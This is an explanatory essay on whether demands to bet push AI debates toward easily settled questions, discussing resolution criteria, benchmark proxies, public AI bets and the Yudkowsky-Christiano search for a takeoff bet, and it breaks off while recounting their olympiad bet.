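# Do demands to bet steer AI debates toward questions that are easy to settle?

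## What does a demand to bet on an AI claim ask for?

People who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence often ask each other to bet. Someone asserts that AI will soon match human experts, or that it is likely to end in disaster, and a listener asks what odds the speaker would take. The request reflects the betting norm, the expectation that someone who asserts a disputed claim should be willing to bet on it. The economist Bryan Caplan uses the phrase "Betting Norm" for his own proposal. He predicted on the economics site Econlib (2015) that if everyone adopted it, both doom-saying and promises of utopia would disappear from public debate. The norm's best-known slogan is the title of economist Tabarrok's post *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012).

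People offer to bet for different reasons. *Betting*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists three: to signal how strongly one holds a view, to find the point on which a debate depends, and to challenge a critic who seems insincere. A bet that serves one of these purposes can serve the others badly.

### The parts of a bet

A bet needs a proposition, odds, stakes, a deadline, a source of truth and a judge. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out a bet with nearly all of these. The proposition is that AI systems will be able to perform at least eight of ten listed tasks, which range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The deadline is the end of 2027.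 If the proposition comes true, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks; if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. They name no fixed source of truth and leave that to a panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, who may consult anyone they like and take months to decide.

A bet's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide it (threshold, source, deadline and judge). A question is resolvable if its answer will be settled by a stated date, under rules both sides accept beforehand. The guidelines *‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommend the "Clairvoyance Test" as a check, and associate it with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could give it a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because a clairvoyant could see every fact about the future and still not know which facts count as decline.

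### Odds and credences

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Two people can bet whenever their credences differ, even if neither is certain. Suppose Ana's credence in a claim is 60% and Ben's is 20%, and a ticket pays $100 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Ana expects the ticket to return 0.6 × $100 = $60 on average, while Ben expects 0.2 × $100 = $20. If Ben sells Ana the ticket for $40, each expects to gain $20 on average.

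The price could have been anything between $20 and $60. At a price of $*p*, Ana expects to gain $(60 − *p*) and Ben expects to gain $(*p* − 20), and both amounts are positive only in that range. The price can also be written as odds. At $40, Ana risks $40 to win $60, which is odds of 3 to 2 against.

It follows that the odds of a bet say rather little about what either side believes. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, a good trade only for someone whose credence is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus's side is a good trade for anyone below 91%, including someone who thinks success quite likely. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and the arithmetic bears them out. (They also pledged to donate their respective sums whoever wins, so that the winner merely chooses where his own donation goes. The money does less work than the odds suggest.)

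People can disagree about how likely a claim is and still find no bet they would both accept under the available rules. Long Bets, a public registry that the Long Now Foundation launched in 2002, requires even odds and at least $200 from each side, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. If one person gives a claim a 10% chance and another gives it 40%, both think it will probably fail, so neither wants the "yes" side at even odds. People may also decline a bet because they dislike risk, doubt that the other party will pay, or don't want to lock up money for years. *Long Term Bets* explains that the operators of Long Bets address the worry about trust by holding the money, reviewing the terms and settling disagreements.

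### Turning "solved" into something a judge can check

Operationalizing a claim means replacing it with something people can observe and check. Most of the work in a bet goes into this step. Even a modest claim about fake news takes a lot of work to operationalize.

In 2018 *AI Magazine*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), began a column called *The AI Bookie* to collect bets among researchers. Its editors asked for predictions that a judge could settle unambiguously and discouraged any too general to evaluate. In 2021 the same editors, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, published five "seed bets" in *Betting on bets* for others to take up and refine. The fifth is that by 2030 AI systems will have "solved" the reliable detection of deliberately falsified news stories, and a judge would have to decide what nearly every word of it means.

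The bettors must first agree on which stories to use. The easy choice is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored. One widely used collection holds 21,417 genuine articles from a single newswire and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Simple programs score about 0.99 on it, where 1 is perfect, so if the bet is settled on this collection, the "yes" side has already won. But Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, also built a program that was given only each article's subject label, and it scored 1.000 because the genuine and fake articles carry different labels. Verma then trained three models on the whole collection and tested them on a separate set of short political claims. All three did worse than a rule that labels every claim true. Verma concedes that part of the drop may come from the switch from articles to short claims, but the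 most likely explanation is that the models had learned to recognise publishers' house styles.

A proxy is a measurable question used in place of the one people care about. Proxies are often harmless. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, gives the example of settling an election bet by credible media reports, which nearly always match the result. The newswire benchmark is a poor proxy for fake-news detection because a program can score very well on it without judging whether anything is true.

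The word "deliberately" is also hard to judge. The labels in that collection go by outlet, and nobody established what any writer intended. A judge who took the word seriously would need evidence of each writer's intent, so most bettors would quietly drop it from the bet.

A bet on an AI claim also has to specify when the system must answer. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 4,392 claims about 737 news events of November 2025. A language model drafted the claims and people checked them. Each AI model saw only the evidence available three days before the headline, that day, or three days after. The model with the best overall average labelled 52% of claims correctly with the earliest evidence, 80% on the day and 82% three days later. Those models are about a year old and newer ones may well do better, but a bettor would still have to say which day counts.

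A related choice is whether to count "cannot tell yet" as a correct answer. In a second round of scoring, Xu and colleagues accepted "ambiguous" as correct wherever the evidence could not support a verdict. With the earliest evidence, this applied to 3,698 of the 4,392 claims, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would score 84%. They also report a measure that weights the three labels equally, which removes this advantage. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) instead counts a fact-checking system's reply that it has too little information as a verdict of "fake", so a system that gives this reply about a false story is scored as correct.

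"Reliable" needs a threshold and a decision about which errors matter. When Verma tested one of the simple programs on unfamiliar topics, it still ranked fake articles above genuine ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on that measure. Yet about 30% of the articles it flagged as fake were genuine. Requiring perfection would not help either. *Best practices for question writing* points out that a question about when 100% of jobs will be automatable may depend on a few bizarre jobs that interest no one. Whether a program met a demand for 100% detection would likewise depend on a few bizarre stories.

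The outcome of a bet can depend on who judges it. On 28 August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several AI models had given it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Two days later Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Both findings can be true, because the questions differed and a chatbot can do better than a search engine while still making mistakes. But a bettor would much prefer one of these judges to the other. The AI Bookie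 editors' method is to count the share of papers at major AI conferences that support each side. That count would still depend on the benchmarks used in the papers, including ones like the newswire collection.

Even "by 2030" could mean by the start of that year or by the end of it, and a problem could count as "solved" when there is a research result, a product or general use of that product. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives a similar example. The answer to "Will Waymo expand to London?" depends on whether a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger counts as expansion, and these may come months apart.

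With the gaps closed, the bet might be that by 31 December 2029, some publicly available AI system will correctly label at least 95% of the false stories and 95% of the true ones in a sample of 1,000, given only material published by the end of the day each story appears. The sample will postdate the system's release and come from at least 50 publishers, each supplying both true and false stories. Three named fact-checking organisations will set the labels by majority vote six months later, and "cannot tell" will count as an error. Ana and Ben could now trade at $40. But the bet no longer covers intent, and it doesn't measure whether readers are any less deceived. Other equally defensible choices would produce a bet with a different likely winner.

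Even a carefully worded bet can need a judge. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Gil recounts that as the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" covered. One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away. The two bettors brought in an arbiter, who was unsure of the ruling even after making it.

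### What the dispute is about

The AI arguments that matter most to people are mostly about larger questions than fake news. People disagree about how hard alignment is, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. They also disagree about how fast and smooth the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, called takeoff, will be, and about whether deploying such systems will end in catastrophe.

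In any of these disputes, a useful bet would be about a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main dispute. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for finding a crux that both people share. In CFAR's example, two people who disagree about school uniforms might find that either would change their mind if they learned they were wrong about whether uniforms soften class distinctions among pupils. The method begins with operationalizing, or putting the disagreement in concrete terms, so CFAR and the advocates of betting both value concreteness. But a question can be concrete and still be nobody's crux. Two people may predict the same benchmark scores and disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the scores mean less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*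 identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize.

Critics of the betting norm think it creates a streetlight effect, in which people discuss the questions that are easiest to settle. All five of the AI Bookie's seed bets concern bounded technical problems or the cost of large models, and none concerns alignment or takeoff. This is weak evidence for the critics' view, because the editors were writing for working researchers and invited bets on anything.

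People also disagree about whether a claim keeps its meaning when it is reworded so that a bet on it can be settled. Gil distinguishes ambiguous questions, where nobody can tell how the rules apply, from misaligned ones, where the rules are clear but settle a different question from the one intended. In one betting market, people bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the source. The launch took place, but the department declined to confirm it, so the market resolved to "no". Tightening the rules removes ambiguity but can make misalignment worse, so Gil sees a case for leaving some discretion to a trusted judge.

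People disagree about whether refusing to name a bet shows anything about sincerity. Caplan thinks it does, and wrote on Econlib (2016) that people who don't bet are "knaves". A dissenting post on Econlib objects that people treat refusal as a sign of insincerity when there are other reasons to refuse. Welty and colleagues, the editors of AI Bookie, report universal approval of the idea of scientific betting but almost no bets. The three full bets they published required what they call arm-twisting, and each took several months to write. They attribute the reluctance to the even chance of being wrong in public, the lack of career credit, and the difficulty of finding a real disagreement, and do not suggest that their colleagues were insincere.

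## Why would the demand favour benchmarks and milestones?

The streetlight effect is named after a joke about a drunkard who drops his house key in the dark and looks for it under a street lamp because the light is better there. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan told it as an existing joke in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioural sciences, and named the habit "the principle of the drunkard's search". He thought the habit spoiled much of the work in behavioural science and much of what philosophers wrote about the field's logic.

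In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most people in AI safety work on easy problems, while humanity's survival probably depends on other ones. He gives two explanations, selection and flinching. To illustrate selection, he imagines a newcomer, Alice, who spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance work. Bob picks an easier problem, gets results, and keeps his funding. Over time, most of the people in the field are like Bob, though nobody has decided that the easy problems matter more. To illustrate flinching, he imagines Carol, who glimpses the hard part of a problem, doesn't see how to approach it, and turns to something more tractable without quite noticing.

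Wentworth is writing about research, not bets. He assumes that the field is searching in the wrong place, though he grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Both of his explanations still apply to betting with little change. If two people spend a month failing to agree on terms for a bet about how hard alignment is, they publish nothing, while two others can agree on a bet about a benchmark score and post it within a day. Published bets will then favour benchmarks even if everyone cares about alignment as much as before. Flinching would do more harm, because it would change what people think and argue about.

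### Four filters

A proposition becomes a bet only if both sides accept a judge, the answer comes soon enough, the terms take little effort to write, and the two sides disagree about how likely the proposition is to be true.

Whoever runs a benchmark publishes the scores, so a bet on it has a ready judge. Most arguments about AI have no such judge, so bettors tend to rely on one from elsewhere. Helm-Burger's *A bet for Samo Burja* responds to Burja's claim on a podcast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might come in 20 to 50 years but not in the next five. Helm-Burger offered $1,000 against $100 that it would come within five. He proposed to settle the bet by a question that already existed, with rules someone else had written, on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people post probabilities without staking money.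 He then set out his real cruxes, neither of which is in the bet. He expects language models to become research tools good enough to speed up scientists' theoretical work, and he thinks neuroscientists have made discoveries that AI researchers have yet to try out.

Waiting for a bet to settle costs money. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* compares the expected return on a bet with what the same money would earn in a stock index fund. In the earlier example, Ben sold Ana a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if a claim is true. Ben puts up the other $60, and since his credence is 20%, he expects $80 back. In a fund that returns 7% a year, $60 grows to $80 in a little over four years. Ana expects $60 back from her $40, which would take about six years in the fund. So if the stakes earn nothing in the meantime, Ben should refuse to bet on any question that takes five years to settle, even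 though he and Ana are 40 points apart. A bet on a benchmark result due next spring would settle long before the fund could match either return.

Someone then has to write the bet's terms. The AI Bookie's full bets took months each, and even people who work faster often end up using whatever figures are public. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) say they found it hard to define a crash. They settled on the revenues of three prominent companies, partly because those figures are public and verifiable. One condition was that Nvidia's data-centre revenue fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, mostly to allow for accidents that could decide the bet without a market crash, such as one of the companies collapsing through fraud.

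These three filters all favour benchmarks and milestones. The need to disagree about the outcome works differently, and can leave two bettors with a question that is even less relevant.

Suppose Ana gives 90% to a catastrophe from AI by 2050 and Ben gives it 5%. Both give 70% to an AI system reaching a certain score on a hard benchmark by the end of next year. They differ by 85 points on the catastrophe, but they can't easily bet on it because, if it happens, Ben may not be alive to pay or Ana to collect. A bet on the benchmark would be easy to settle by the end of next year, but a ticket that pays $100 if the system reaches the score is worth $70 to each of them, so no price leaves both expecting a gain. Eventually they find that they disagree about whether a certain company will release its next model before June, which Ana thinks is 65% likely and Ben 35%. If Ana buys a $100 ticket on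 the release from Ben for $50, each expects to gain $15, so they make that bet.

Ana and Ben will learn very little about the risk of catastrophe from the release date. For example, an early release might move Ana from 90% to 90.7% and a late one might move her to 88.7%, while Ben would go from 5% to 6.3% or 4.3%. (These figures are consistent with their starting estimates. For Ana, who gives an early release a 65% chance, 0.65 × 90.7 + 0.35 × 88.7 = 90.) Either way, the gap between them would shrink only from 85 points to 84.4.

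The benchmark result could have been more informative. Suppose Ana thinks a catastrophe is 96% likely if AI reaches the score and 76% likely if it doesn't, which again averages out at 90%, while Ben stays at 5% in both cases. Ana's estimate would then rise by 6 points or fall by 14, depending on the result. They can't bet on the result because they agree about how likely it is and disagree about what it would mean.

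In symbols, let *E* be the proposition on offer and *C* the claim that people care about. A bet requires a gap between two people's credences in the same proposition:

|*P*(Ana)(*E*) − *P*(Ben)(*E*)|

The value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their credence in another, depends on a gap within one person's views:

|*P*(Ana)(*C* given *E*) − *P*(Ana)(*C* given not *E*)|

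Either gap can be large while the other is near zero. People who want a bet look for a question where the first gap is large, and that question will be a crux only if the second gap happens to be large too.

### Peripheral tests in consciousness science

Consciousness researchers have run into a similar difficulty in adversarial collaborations, where scientists with rival theories design experiments together and write down beforehand what each theory predicts. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, describe part of a collaboration among three theories, in which every theory must make a prediction about every experiment. They warn that this requirement can lead to compromises, where the tests may bear on a peripheral prediction, such as how particular neurons respond, and have little to do with the theories' main subject.

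Their own experiment illustrates this. One of the three theories holds that what a person consciously sees can change only when the person actively samples the scene, for instance by moving the eyes or shifting attention. Volunteers watch a moving pattern that makes a stationary target fade from awareness. In one condition, they then move their eyes to where the target was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves, so that the retina receives the same input. The theory's supporters confidently predict that the target will reappear sooner when the eyes move. The two rival theories don't treat active sampling as necessary, so their supporters need extra assumptions to predict anything, and they only weakly predict either no difference or a difference in the same direction. A null result would badly damage the first theory, but a positive result would be only slight evidence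 against its rivals.

As a remedy, Robinson and colleagues recommend running several experiments, each testing an idea central to a different theory. The leading supporters of each theory state in advance how confident they are, and nobody declares a result until all the experiments are finished. Bettors could copy this by writing a set of bets, some central to one side's view and some to the other's, but two people arguing online will rarely have the patience. The consciousness researchers, who had a foundation's funding, held their first workshops in 2020 and were still collecting data when they published the protocol in December 2025.

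However, the process of agreeing on terms can itself be useful. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, often because they had to argue at length over definitions and methods. Few abandoned their theory, but the most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem. Nobody who had dropped a project replied to the survey, so the findings cover only projects that were not dropped.

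### What people have bet on

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. They meant it to be the first bet on the Long Bets registry. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake, and Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. Alan Turing had left open how long the conversation should last and how expert the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil 2002) specifies both. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours per trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer must convince two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that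 of at least two of the humans.

The bet's strict terms have already mattered. In 2014, some people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, and Kurzweil rejected the claims though he stood to gain from them. Rao (June 2026) reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two language models had convinced people they were human, but that alone doesn't decide the bet, which requires the full procedure. Barnett (2020) put the bet to Metaculus forecasters in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance.

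Kurzweil could still lose for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, one trader argues in the comments on *AGI When?* that no company will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test demands. The test was also largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge University. Long bets generally run the risk that their measure will fall out of use, because the bettors have to fix it at the start.

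The bet between Marcus and Brundage fits the streetlight critique less well. No leaderboard ranks Pulitzer-calibre books, and the judges have wide discretion. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has tried because it wouldn't be profitable. Both men agreed beforehand that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so the bet is close to what they disagree about.

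Even so, the filters changed the list of tasks. The two men dropped physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because hardware progress is unpredictable and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they also narrowed the task of translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. It now covers only proofs that rest on results already in formal libraries, or within a little extra reading of them, and a suggested test is to translate 20 papers with no failures. All ten tasks come from Marcus's earlier proposals, so the list is not the balanced set that the consciousness researchers recommend.

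In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote on 2 September that AI had still solved "approximately zero" of the bet's ten tasks, though the judges may disagree with him. On separate questions with a later deadline, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would translate arbitrary proofs into a form that a computer can check.

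In mid-2026, the median forecasts on two much-cited Metaculus questions were September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and 1,900 the second, compared with 168 who had forecast whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. To count as weakly general, one system must pass an easy version of the Turing test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on an American university entrance exam, and play an old Atari video game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), which summarises a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, reported in February that AI had met every condition except the Atari game. The tally is generous because it credits three different models rather than one. But it does mean that the arrival date of "weakly general AI" may depend on when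 somebody tests a model on a video game.

The question on general AI is more demanding. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its rules, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify it as a machine. It must also assemble a model car from instructions and do well on tests of programming and general knowledge. Critics object that a developer could train a system for exactly these tasks. A small Manifold market on this objection, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76% for "too weak" in April 2026, though it has so little money in it that the figure means almost nothing. It will be settled by whether the person who opened it feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The opener went back to personal judgement because the written rules seemed not to capture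 what matters.

What an organisation has announced is easier to check than what its AI can do. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* had a deadline of 31 July 2026 and depended on an official statement, so a government that built AGI in secret would not have changed the answer from "no". A Metaculus question about whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it has resolved to "no".

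Contracts on which company has the "best" model need a definition of "best", and a leaderboard is the easiest one to use. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) relied on scores in a competition built around ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. When the question opened in July 2025, AI systems scored far below people on such puzzles. A year later, Metaculus forecasters expected the top score on the benchmark to reach about 96.5% before 2027. Scores that high would barely distinguish one strong model from another, so anyone writing a new contract would need a new benchmark.

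Nearly all of these prominent cases concern AI capabilities, including Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* and a 2022 bet built largely on benchmark scores. The main exceptions concern announcements and company revenues. The cases aren't a random sample, so we can't infer from them what share of all AI bets concern capabilities.

### A bettor who refused the measure

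People sometimes turn down a convenient measure. In one online exchange, a sceptic was willing to bet that AGI would not exist by 2033, but saw no reason for anyone to take the other side, since a believer would gain nothing from being paid after AGI arrived. Someone suggested betting on a shorter-term indicator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

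The sceptic refused, arguing that the time horizon was no better a sign of progress towards AGI than the amount of text a model can take in at once. The sceptic thought a better measure would be how much AI speeds up working programmers, and METR had at that time found that it slowed them down by 19%. But even with this measure, the sceptic thought, failing to clear a low bar would mean that AI is probably far from human level, while clearing it would prove little. A computer that plays chess badly clearly lacks human-level intelligence, but so did Deep Blue, which played superbly.

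A bet on an easy test could teach people a lot about whether AI is close to human level, but only if AI fails the test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is close. If it is, it will pass the test 99% of the time, and if it isn't, it will still pass 70% of the time. A pass would raise the 20% chance only to about 26%, while a failure would cut it to less than 1%.

Others accept the same measure. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 90% probability that AI agents would manage software tasks of eight hours or more, at a 50% success rate, by the end of March 2027, and named METR's evaluations as a source. The forecast was correct, as METR's published estimates passed eight hours in early 2026. A bet on it would have had a clear winner, but the sceptic would have had no reason to think differently about AGI, because they had already said that the measure was irrelevant.

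### Whether bets crowd out other discussion

The filters explain why bets would lean towards capabilities, and the cases are consistent with this. But a skewed set of bets doesn't establish the critics' larger claim that the demand to bet pulls attention away from alignment, takeoff and catastrophe. Bets may add discussion of benchmarks without reducing discussion of anything else.

The best-known bettors still discuss questions that a bet can't settle. In a note to their bet, Marcus and Brundage say it doesn't reflect what either of them hopes for. Brundage thinks there should be "brakes" on rapid progress, and Marcus worries about fast technical progress without major progress on alignment. In another essay, Marcus says he twice offered to bet Elon Musk $1 million on predictions of superhuman AI and got no reply, but most of the essay is about Musk's record, his motives and the credulity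 of the press, which no bet would settle. This is evidence from only two or three people, though, and we wouldn't see essays from people who avoided these subjects.

To show that demands to bet displace questions that are hard to settle, a researcher would need a comparison. They could ask some pairs of opponents to find a bet and others only to discuss their disagreement, then measure how much time each group spends on questions that neither side can settle. They could also compare a forum's topics before and after betting became customary there, though other changes over the same period might explain any difference.

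*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* studies scientific discovery, not argument. In its laboratory experiment, participants searched for valuable projects. When the experimenters revealed the value of an attractive but second-best project, participants earned less and made fewer breakthroughs, because more of them relied on what others had found and fewer produced new data. The paper also finds support for its theory in research on the genetic origins of human diseases.

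The experiment makes displacement more plausible because it shows that an easily assessed option can draw people away from a better one. Something similar could happen in an AI debate if everyone cites the same benchmark chart and nobody works out what would count as evidence about alignment. But a scientist who takes up one project usually has to give up another, while someone who bets on a benchmark can still argue about alignment. How far the result applies to AI debates depends on how scarce attention is in them, which the experiment did not measure.

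There is also a case for betting on questions that are easy to settle. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), from a physics blog, points out that scientists can build technology, unlike the drunkard who searches under a streetlight because he can see there. If they wanted night-vision goggles to search the rest of the park, it would make sense to assemble them under the lamp, where the screws are visible. Bets on easy questions might similarly produce a record of who forecasts well, or practice at writing terms that hold up. Both would be worth having if they also helped with questions that are hard to settle. A forecaster who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may or may not be good at predicting whether alignment will fail.

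## What happened when Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet on takeoff?

The best-documented attempt to turn a dispute about takeoff into a bet began in September 2021, in an online chat between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. Both took the danger seriously but disagreed about what the years before it would look like.

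Christiano expected a smooth takeoff. He argued that before anyone can build an AI that transforms the world, someone else can build a slightly worse one, and people will put it to use. At some point AI would double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. In a 2018 essay he had expressed this view in terms of economic growth, predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

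Yudkowsky expected an abrupt takeoff. He thought an AI that improves itself could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies down if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average but runs away at 1.001. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, yet none has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. In his main scenario, the economy grows at an ordinary rate until the world suddenly ends.

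In November 2021 Christiano publicly offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic related to AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. The offer was largely a challenge to Yudkowsky, who had written that the people who found essays like Christiano's convincing were the same people who kept being surprised by breakthroughs such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano thought that anyone who says this should be able to name a future event that his opponents will get wrong. He added that if the two of them turned out to agree about the near future, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim five years later that events had proved him right.

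### The candidates that failed

Yudkowsky mostly suggested events he thought fit Christiano's view of takeoff but not his own. In a comment on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he listed three: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends.

Christiano did not expect the first of these. He thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until people had faced the danger from misaligned AI, and he assumed Yudkowsky also expected spending on that scale eventually. So neither suggestion gave them much to bet on.

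Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree about economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win a bet on it only if the world ended first. Christiano gave more than a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He tried to fix the bet by offering to concede once the world seemed likely to end in less than four years. He admitted that this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could still hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

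Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts were hard to tell apart on most questions about the near future. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until a sudden end, and Christiano expected steady growth throughout, so both would predict next year by extending current trends. To get around this, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had worked on forecasting AI, suggested in a discussion she published with them that they choose a basket of performance measures and bet on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years.

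Yudkowsky expected this to fail too. He imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to go from human to superhuman level. Christiano would reply that this was a fine trend and that he would bet on it continuing, and Yudkowsky would protest that it was *his* trend. Christiano said that a view with no distinctive near-term predictions shouldn't get credit for near-term events.

Yudkowsky also distrusted whatever was easy to measure. He thought that once people try to raise a score, it often stays on trend but no longer reflects what made it worth measuring, a problem known as Goodhart's law. People's own sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on. This objection, which he made while looking for a bet, is close to the streetlight critique.

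Commercial products looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would quickly reach some revenue below $10 million a year and then double it annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by five years of stagnation or by a huge leap within two, so he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. Christiano wanted a single figure that one of them would bet above and the other below, but they didn't find one. They came closer to a bet on romantic chatbots. Christiano would have been fairly surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion, while Yudkowsky had the impression that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI could drive freely on the roads. But Yudkowsky worried that self-driving cars might make their $10 billion in some lightly regulated niche, and he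 thought they were both still only describing how they pictured the future.

The most useful lead was about the size of technical breakthroughs. Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea helped as much as spending four times as much on computing. He would count it as significant evidence against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab at the time, by a factor of ten on machine translation in the following year. Yudkowsky expected more big jumps than Christiano did and was encouraged.

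A bet would have been hard to check because it needed companies to publish how much computing they had used, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would do so for expensive models. Even past cases were hard to score. Christiano thought the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, showed roughly a 100-fold gain in efficiency for English-to-German translation. A reader who calculated the gain from the paper's figures got anything from no gain to more than 300-fold, depending on the method.

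They also considered the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Yudkowsky replied that he was mainly confident that the growth wouldn't happen. He put the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the world ended within five years, and perhaps 65% if it ended later. Christiano then said that such a proof wouldn't be very surprising, and they moved on.

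Yudkowsky had also warned that existing methods might prove the hypothesis while still far from AGI, so neither man treated it as much of a test.

### How they arrived at the olympiad

The bet they did make came out of a passing remark. In their public exchange of November 2021, Christiano mentioned theorem-proving. Yudkowsky wondered whether he was more optimistic about it than Christiano, and asked what Christiano expected AI theorem-provers to be unable to do within five years. Christiano named the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems, each marked out of seven, over two sessions of four and a half hours, and roughly the top 8% win gold, according to Epoch AI (2025).

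Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and an AI win at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%, then 2%, and the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. A reader suggested betting on an existing version of the question, the IMO Grand Challenge, because its terms were already written, and noted that Metaculus forecasters gave it about 8%. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16%, which he said he got by doubling the Metaculus figure.

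Christiano then looked through past contests and found that solving four problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered, so he raised his estimate from 4% to 8%. He kept 4% for solving the contest's hardest problem. He defined this as problem six, but used problem three instead if six was geometry, or if three was combinatorics (roughly, the math of counting and arranging things) and six was algebra.

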